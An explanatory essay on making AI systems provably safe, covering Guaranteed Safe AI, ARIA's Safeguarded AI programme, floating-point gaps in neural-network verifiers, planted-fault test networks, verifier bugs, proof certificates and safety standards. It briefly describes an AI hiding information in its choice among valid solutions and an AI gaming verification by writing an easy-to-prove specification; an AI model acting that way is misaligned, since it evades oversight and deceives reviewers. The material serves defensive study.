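A correct specification can still leave an AI system too much freedom. If 1,024 delivery schedules all satisfy it, the choice among them can carry ten bits of hidden information to someone who knows the code. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that satisfies the specification. The system could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit, though the time it takes to answer might convey more.

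Ammann doesn't expect Guaranteed Safe AI to work for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. The approach is meant for areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating, because supporters cite simple, closed systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of powerful general AI to argue that it is needed. The complaint is fair, although verified control of a power grid would be valuable even if it didn't make chatbots safer.

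### What AI-written proofs change

Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work. In her letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann notes that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or about a day per line for one person. Dickson expected AI to help with such proofs, but argued that modelling and specification are the hardest parts, and that AI might not be useful for them until it is dangerously capable.

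The first part of that prediction came true in 2026. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026), or nearly 1.5 million per library, far more than anyone will read. In the words of a British call for research proposals quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Nobody has to read Claude's proofs, because a small, trusted program checks each step.

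People still have to read the specifications. In another project from 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies this one-line property, even though the property seems to capture what a compression program is for. Proving that the files get smaller, or that other programs can open them, requires a further specification.

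AI can also help with specifications, for example by producing surprising cases that a draft allows. But a proof checker can't verify that the specification is the right one. If an AI system writes both the specification and the proof, it can succeed by choosing a property that is easy to prove, so someone has to review the specification independently. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for the British programme, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce.

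Cheap proofs therefore weaken the objection that formal methods cost too much, at least for software. They do little to answer the objections about world models. The 2026 results concern programs, whose instructions are available in full, and there is no such complete description of the human body or a busy street.

They also do not provide a definition of a pedestrian. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone, a project that aims to prove that the fast software which runs large language models computes the same function as a simple mathematical description of the model. That specification is exact, even for a very large network. A successful proof would show that the software runs the network faithfully, but the network's answers may be as wrong as before. An AI system could also label images for a learned definition more accurately than people do, which might make γ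 very small, but γ would still have to be measured by testing.

### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

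The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had stopped an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for this work because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the money to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It later cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications and chose cybersecurity as the main area for demonstrations. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, though Dalrymple remains an adviser. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

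As of early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new cybersecurity projects that will try to produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The projects share £22 million. Physical applications from the first round continue, including one that models pharmaceutical supply chains.

ARIA's programme has moved towards problems where exact specifications are easiest to find. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, rather than conceding that the critics were right about world models. Hatfield-Dodds had called Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The cancelled round might have supplied one for a physical system. Ammann's plan still includes energy, transport and medical devices as later goals, and leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027.

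## The gap between the verified model and the running program

Even with the right specification, a proof may not apply to the program that runs in the car. Most verifiers assume the network calculates with real numbers, which can have unlimited digits, but a computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every step.

The 64-bit format known as double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2^53 it can represent only every second whole number. If a computer calculates 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right, it can't store 2^53 + 1 exactly. It gets 0 if it rounds that sum down (towards minus infinity) to 2^53. Subtracting first, as in 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, gives the correct answer, 1. Both results are the same in the default mode, which rounds to the nearest representable number.

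A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the order of addition can vary. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and work on them at the same time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and even how many images the network processes at once. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores on two machines, or on one machine at different times.

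Rounding can also break a property that is true of the formula. SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for an input slightly above 15. A proof that the formula never falls would therefore not hold for the program.

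### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the outputs of the network computed in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the running program can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness. If a verifier rounds its interval bounds outwards at every step, the bounds always contain the exact sum, but a program that adds the same numbers in a different order can produce a rounded result outside them. They suspect that finding the order that gives the most extreme result is NP-hard.

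To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers with a hidden fault that appears only at a certain precision or with certain orders of addition. These networks normally label 98.11% of test images correctly, but only 0.11% when the fault appears. The team ran eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) in ten configurations on 100 images. A configuration passed a test if it certified none of the images.

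| What triggers the fault | Where the fault appeared | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (32 or 64 bits) | at one of the two precisions | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 setups | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 setups | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 setups | 10 of 10 |

No configuration was practically sound. The last row is the weakest evidence of a practical problem, because the fault never appeared in any setup tested. The precision result is stronger evidence, because someone could verify a network at 64 bits, run it at 32 bits (the default in the main machine learning libraries), and find that it mislabels nearly everything.

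### Ordinary networks and altered ones

Those networks were designed to mislead, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also examined ordinary ones. Lipschitz-based certification calculates a number L that limits how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input changes. If the winning label leads every other label by more than L × ε, no input change of length up to ε can alter the label. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that does this calculation exactly but assumes that the network itself doesn't round.

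For three ordinary 32-bit image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, at least 70,000 times smaller than the usual radii. At the usual radii, a search found no certified test image with another image in range that the classifier labelled differently. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most certificates have plenty of margin.

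Murray then altered the weights to make rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered MNIST network still labelled 98.33% of digits correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

Rounding is therefore mainly a security problem at 32 bits. It poses little risk at normal radii to a company that trains and verifies its own network, but a greater risk to one that buys a network, along with a proof of robustness, from a supplier it doesn't trust.

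### Remedies and their costs

Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on order. It stores each value as a whole number of small steps, such as 1/65,536, and whole numbers add up to the same total in any order unless the total exceeds the available range. Developers have to convert the network, which changes its weights slightly, and verify the converted version. They also need a range wide enough for the largest sums and steps small enough for the smallest weights.

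Another option is to fix the hardware, software, precision and order of every calculation. Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation is practically sound if it follows the same order and rounding rules as the program. But the operator may have to give up some of the parallel processing that makes graphics processors fast, and the proof may no longer apply after a software update.

Murray instead allows for the worst possible rounding. The winning label must lead by more than

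L × ε + rounding error at the original image + rounding error at any image within ε

The error bounds hold whatever order each neuron's products are added in, and the new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments. The extra margin reduced the share of certified images only from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. The rounding bound grows with the overall size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are very large compared with the radius. A handwriting classifier with the same architecture lost only 1.2 percentage points. Running the CIFAR-10 network at 64 bits before deployment, to measure its rounding errors more closely, raised the share to 32.95%.

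Murray's method certified nothing at 16 bits, yet many AI chips use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers to save time and energy. The method also covers only networks made of fully connected layers, which excludes most modern image classifiers.

Software verifiers already model rounding and can check a program's code directly, but they did poorly when Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small neural network programs with known answers. On average, the tools were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest. About a fifth of their verdicts were wrong, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

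### When is a counterexample real?

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a verifier that reports a counterexample. Suppose a specification requires a score above zero. The verifier finds an image for which it calculates a score of −0.00002, but other software calculates +0.00003 for the same image.

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a property could therefore be true as written but false once the limits were relaxed, so one tool could correctly prove it while another submitted an accepted counterexample.

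In 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks, and sorted the results as follows:

- If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had reported a proof received a penalty.
- If the output came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still earned full points, but its counterexample didn't count against tools that had reported a proof.

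The image with scores of −0.00002 and +0.00003 falls into the second group, so two tools can still earn full points for opposite answers. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Always running the check in ONNX Runtime makes it reproducible, but ONNX Runtime rounds too, and another program could put a borderline image on the other side of the limit.

### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and can contain bugs. Some also call optimisation software that makes its own rounding errors. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on a network that other researchers had designed in 2021 to trigger such errors, and three gave wrong results.

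False proofs are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to many difficult tasks. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from VNN-COMP 2023 in which Marabou reported proofs for every task in a group of vision transformers, and no other tool could find a counterexample. The results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

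The 2026 results for vision transformers look similar. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. Its answers may be correct, but on CIFAR-100, another set of image tasks, ACT proved only 35 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The organisers score each group of tasks relative to the best tool, so any false proofs would also have lowered every other tool's score.

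SoundnessBench tests verifiers on tasks where the right answer is known. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to be wrong at chosen points and right on nearby inputs. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these tasks must have a bug. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points were typically less than a thousandth of a unit from the decision boundary, with each input value ranging from −1 to 1.

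Three tools gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces patches of an image with their averages. Both tools used a library, auto_LiRPA, that was written as if the patches never overlapped or left gaps. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the fault, since they shared it. The library's developers have fixed it. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs that missed 29 of the 30 counterexamples planted in three other networks. Its developers suspected a problem with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but didn't find the exact cause.

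VNN-COMP adopted SoundnessBench, but Kaulen and colleagues report that every task in the 2025 version had a counterexample. The 2026 version also includes provable tasks, so a tool can no longer be right on every task by always reporting a counterexample. α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the 60 tasks and Vibecheck settled 53, but Vibecheck scored higher because α,β-CROWN's answer on the remaining task was penalised. Each penalty deducts 150 points, which cancels out 15 correct answers.

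Across the main track in 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 1,135 answers as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These figures don't show how many proofs were false, because they also count cases where a tool correctly detected a violation but submitted an invalid counterexample. Agate, for example, had a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The other five tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, had no answers counted in these figures. This is good evidence that they are sound, but not proof, because a false proof is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample.

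### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record its reasoning so that a simpler program can check it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) recommends this because proving an entire mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible.

Take the tiny network from the hand proof, f(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2), and the claim that f(x) is always positive. In the case where the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, a counterexample would have to satisfy two conditions:

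0.5 + x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0

Adding the two conditions gives 0.5 ≤ 0, which is false, so this case contains no counterexample. The certificate is a list of multipliers, one for each condition (here 1 and 1). The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions like these has no solution.

The complete certificate is a tree of all the splits the verifier made, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the branches cover every case and that each list leads to a contradiction. It doesn't need to search and can use exact fractions, as *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes. If rounding led the verifier to a false proof, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

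*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof certificates to the verifier Marabou. The original certificate checker was written in C++ and could have the same kinds of bugs and rounding errors as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) replaced it with a checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including the use of the Farkas lemma.

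The main obstacle is the size of the certificates. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a certificate grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. A way to guarantee short certificates for every true property would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in complexity theory. An early version of the Imandra checker, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), could save time by accepting parts of a proof unchecked, which gives up some of the benefit of checking.

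VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates for proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Researchers can also prove parts of a verifier correct once, instead of checking each of its answers. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for one component of the verifier VeRAPAk.

With a certificate, users no longer have to trust the verifier, but they still have to trust the checker and the software that translates the network and specification into linear conditions. A mistake in that translation would produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Until 2026, the competition's specification language had no well-defined syntax, and tools differed subtly in what they accepted. The new version has a formal grammar.

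A Marabou certificate also describes the real-number network, so checking it exactly doesn't show that the running program has the property. Murray's certifier does account for the program's rounding, and Murray proved the theory behind it in Rocq. The Rocq proof covers only one order of addition, although the written argument covers every order. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified.

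## How safety standards set a tolerable level of error

Engineers who can't rule out errors have to decide how many they can accept, which depends on what the errors lead to. Suppose a classifier makes an error and reads a 30 sign as an 80. If the car then speeds up to 80 on a residential street, its speed is a hazard, meaning a system state that can lead to harm. Harm occurs only if the car hits something or someone. Most errors cause no harm, because the street is empty, the driver brakes, or the traffic is too slow for the car to speed up.

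### Calculating the risk

Safety engineers combine these steps into one number:

risk = dangerous errors per hour × chance that each leads to harm × severity of the harm

Here is an example with invented figures:

1. A car passes 10 speed-limit signs an hour and misreads 1 in 1,000, so it makes 0.01 errors an hour.
2. 5% of the errors are dangerous, which gives 5 × 10^-4 dangerous errors an hour.
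3. One dangerous error in 100,000 leads to a crash, which gives 5 × 10^-9 crashes an hour.
4. Each crash kills 0.1 people on average, so the risk is 5 × 10^-10 deaths an hour.

A million such cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would have two of these crashes a year and one death every five years.

A more accurate classifier isn't always safer. If 5% of one classifier's errors are dangerous, a second classifier that makes half as many errors, 20% of them dangerous, would cause twice as many deaths.

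The third step is usually the least certain. If one dangerous error in 1,000 led to a crash, the fleet would have 200 crashes a year instead of two, and we can't determine which figure is right by testing the classifier on photographs. The average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Every car with the same network has the same error set, so if the network misreads a particular sign outside a school, the children there bear much of the risk.

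### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are applied. If the car compares each sign with a map, and this catches 90% of the dangerous errors, the residual risk is 5 × 10^-11 deaths an hour. More measures would reduce it further, but it would be zero only if the car were never driven.

British law requires many companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. A company must take a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Over ten years, the fleet without maps would have two deaths, and the map check would prevent 1.8 of them. If the check costs £1 per car, or £1 million in total, that is about £560,000 per death prevented. The British government values preventing a road death at roughly £2 million, so the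 company would have to add the check. A second camera that costs £50 per car and prevents half of the remaining deaths would cost £500 million per death prevented, and the company could almost certainly leave it out.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets limits on this calculation. It treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as intolerable in nearly all circumstances if it is above about 1 in 10,000, and as broadly acceptable if it is below about 1 in a million.

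ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") puts a price on life, which some people object to, but a company that ignored cost would buy a second camera with money that could save far more people elsewhere. A more practical objection is that the company estimates both the costs and the benefits, and has an interest in the result. ALARP is also harder to apply to learned components, because nobody knows in advance how many dangerous errors another million training images would remove.

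Another approach is to accept a machine that is at least as safe as a person doing the same job. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This approach is appealing because rejecting a car that is safer than human drivers leads to more deaths.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are counted. The American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013 includes crashes involving drunk drivers, which accounted for about 31% of road deaths that year. Without those deaths, the rate falls to roughly 0.75. The roads and weather have to match too, since a car that drives only on dry motorways should have a lower death rate than an average that includes icy lanes. And a machine can kill fewer people overall while killing some whom any human driver would have avoided.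 Their families may not accept the lower average as a justification, and it's not clear that they should.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The aviation target of less than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per flight hour looks like a measurement, but it is a share of a budget. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore allowed new aircraft one such accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them. Less severe failures have higher limits:

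| Effect of the failure | Highest average rate per flight hour | Development level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10^-9 | A |
| Hazardous | 10^-7 | B |
| Major | 10^-5 | C |
| Minor | 10^-3 | D |

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). One set of limits applies to systems that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and the other to systems that work often or continuously:

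| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The engineer works backwards from the tolerable risk. If a boiler would explode once in 100 years without protection, and once in 50,000 years is tolerable, the shutdown system may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, so it needs SIL 2.

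The hypothetical road-sign classifier makes 5 × 10^-4 dangerous errors an hour, which is 50 times the limit even for SIL 1. To meet SIL 1 on its own, it could misread at most 1 sign in 50,000, and for SIL 4 at most 1 in 50 million. But the limits apply to the whole safety function, so other parts of the car can compensate for some of the classifier's errors.

### Why software standards prescribe a process

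Engineers can measure how quickly physical parts wear out, but software doesn't wear out. Testing also can't demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour in any reasonable time. Software standards therefore prescribe how to develop the program. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Developers write requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and test the code against them. For the higher levels, they must also show that their tests exercise the code's structure thoroughly. The standard states that reaching a level doesn't imply any particular failure rate.

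Levy and Perl cite the result as a model for AI, reporting that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software developed and certified under the standard. This excellent record depends on what counts as a software failure. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of wrong readings from one sensor. The software did what its flawed requirements specified.

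Without a measured rate, engineers can also improve the wrong component. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives an example of a system that fails if software A and mechanical part B both fail, or if part C fails alone. B has a failure rate of 10^-2 and C of 10^-5. Engineers commonly give the software an implausibly low rate, such as 10^-31, which makes C look like the only problem. If they could justify only 10^-2 for the software, A and B would fail together at a rate of 10^-4, assuming independence. That would account for about 91% of the system's failures. The company might have spent its money improving C and then claimed that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable.

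Ashmore accepts that measuring reliability isn't practical for every program, and so doubts that standards will ever require it. Where it is practical, doing only what the standard requires can miss chances to reduce risk.

The process approach fits learned components much worse than ordinary programs. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A network learns its behaviour from examples instead of written requirements, and nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Testers also can't judge their tests in the usual way, by measuring how much of the code they run. An ordinary program might handle aircraft above and below 10,000 feet with different code, so testers must try both cases. A network puts every input through the same calculations, so a single photograph can run 100% of the code and reveal almost nothing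 about how the network handles other photographs.

The standards bodies reached the same conclusion. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviews existing standards to explain why developers can't rely on them for AI and what a new standard would have to cover.

### Hazards without a fault

In cars, the older standard ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults, such as a broken chip or a programming mistake. But a camera and a network can both work exactly as designed and still misread a sign in low sun. ISO 21448, which ISO published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind, along with foreseeable misuse by the driver. It divides driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

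| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | fix the design, restrict its use, and test again | check that the system works |
| Unknown | search for them and make them known | no action needed |

Suppose engineers discover that low sun makes the network misread signs. They can add a better camera, retrain the network, or switch the function off in low sun. Each choice moves scenarios out of the known and hazardous group. They look for unknown hazards by driving test cars in varied conditions and running simulations. They can stop once they can argue that the residual risk from both hazardous groups is low enough by criteria they have chosen and justified themselves.

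Unknown hazardous scenarios are the difficult group. If a company drives 10,000 representative hours without meeting a hazard missing from its list, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 such hazards per 10,000 hours. The million cars in the example drive 400 million hours a year, so they could meet unlisted hazards up to 120,000 times in that period.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both road standards to AI. Developers following it derive safety requirements for the learned component, manage its training and test data, analyse its errors, and keep monitoring it after release. The document doesn't set an error rate that every classifier must meet. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full international standard but must eventually convert into one or withdraw.

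### Aviation's rules for learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved further towards binding rules. EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by their relationship with the people using them. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems act under human oversight, and level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the development levels A to D, which reflect how severe a failure would be.

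EASA's guidance centres on "learning assurance", which extends the process approach to data and training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the developer has to document where the data came from, show that they represent the operating domain, test the network on independent data, and show that moving it to the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade its behaviour. At first, EASA will accept only networks trained on labelled examples before use, and none at development levels A or B.

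One objective in the guidance is to provide "quantifiable generalization bounds", which are limits on how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on its training data. This objective is hard to meet with theory alone, because the simple bound on training data derived earlier requires far too many examples for a large network. A fresh test set gives a far tighter limit, but the developer must then rely on sampling again.

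None of this guidance is law. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. The proposal sets general requirements for systems that assist or cooperate with people, and a second proposal will adapt them to particular areas of aviation. The newest guidance, which adds level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, is also only a proposed version, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August.

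SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing the industry standard that would show developers how to comply, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE first planned to publish it by the end of 2025, but the target moved to June 2026 in SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), and then to 31 December 2026 on the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which lists the standard as a draft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first version covers only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

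The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the draft concentrates on the development process rather than the finished network. It expects developers to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the network's expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and then to show that the finished network meets them. The FAA has a good point, because a company can document its data perfectly and still produce a network that misreads signs.

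Measuring failure rates is also more realistic at the lower levels. Showing a rate below 10^-3 per hour takes about 3,000 failure-free hours. Showing a rate below 10^-5 takes about 300,000, which is expensive but possible for a fleet, whereas Level B needs 30 million.

The FAA has tried its approach on a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function, since the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. The FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough, but it didn't lower the requirements even though the network was only one part of a larger system.

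### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The University of York's AMLAS, published in 2021, is a method for building one for a learned component. It has six stages, which for the road-sign classifier might look like this:

1. Define the classifier's role in the car's safety. If the car may have at most 10^-5 dangerous misreadings an hour, and nothing else catches them, the classifier may misread at most 1 sign in 50,000.
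2. Turn that into requirements for the classifier, such as the distance at which it must read a sign and the weather in which it must work.
3. Show that the data cover those conditions.
4. Show that the developers chose and trained the network with these requirements in mind.
5. Verify the trained network with tests on separate data, formal proofs, or both.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements once it runs in the car.

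At each stage of AMLAS, the developer records a claim, the evidence for it, and why the evidence supports it. A reviewer can use this record to find weak points, such as a training set with no examples of snow. AMLAS is guidance with no legal force, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee behind the aviation standard drew on it.

A safety case can fail because the people who write it already believe its conclusion. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and should have revealed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A developer whose network has scored 99.9% on a benchmark could easily make the same mistake.

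### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets no numerical limit on errors. *Article 9*, as given on the European Commission's website, requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design, control the risks they can't eliminate, and inform users. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". Developers must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are set in advance and suit the system's purpose.

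Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life. Developers must state the accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where relevant, include measures against adversarial examples.

An early critique, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that the Commission's draft set an unworkable test of acceptability and should take reasonableness and cost into account. The final text does this only partly. It limits Article 9 to risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design or information, but its "technically feasible" standard, unlike ALARP, does not explicitly allow for cost. A strict reading could therefore require the £50 camera regardless of cost.

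These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set dates in August 2026 and August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

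The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own sectors' laws, so Articles 9 and 15 won't apply directly to a car's road-sign classifier. Those laws must still take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, and EASA wrote its proposed rules in response to this.

### Should regulators state an acceptable error rate?

Levy and Perl complain that no major framework for AI defines acceptable risk in numbers or explains how to check it. They want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability for each use, and a separate technical test of whether a system meets it. This would at least make clear who had made the value judgement. Under Article 9, the developer chooses the threshold and in many cases also assesses whether the system complies.

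The complaint is accurate for the AI Act, but some sector rules contain numbers. The EU's rules for speed-limit recognition require the correct limit for 90% of the distance driven, with a human driver still responsible. Its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit. That is roughly a third of the American rate for human drivers, which is about 3.3 × 10^-7 deaths per hour at an average of 30 miles an hour.

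The gap between 90% and 10^-7 shows why a single error limit for all AI would make little sense. The same error probability leads to very different risks, depending on what happens after the error. An aviation regulator knows which failures pilots can handle and has decades of accident records, while a general AI regulator has no comparable knowledge or records.

Leaving the matter to each sector also has drawbacks. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into machinery law. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake doesn't engage. They argue that technical standards can't fill the gap in the meantime, because a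 standard can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

The sector approach is weakest in fields with no tradition of measuring failures. Nobody has agreed how often a hiring system may reject a good candidate, and no accident investigators count the mistakes. Levy and Perl's proposal would help most there, if the authority chose error rates that a test could demonstrate. The 10^-9 rate in their braking example is far too low for their method to demonstrate by sampling.

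## How systems are designed to withstand misclassification

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but gave her a series of wrong labels. A car can mislabel a person and still avoid her. The report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains why this car failed to do so.

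### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

The car was travelling at about 44 mph. This is how its software labelled Herzberg and responded:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
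| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between stationary and along the next lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's way | holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's way | sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

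She was walking across the lanes the whole time, but whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. Without that record, it couldn't work out her direction, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as cars and bicycles normally do.

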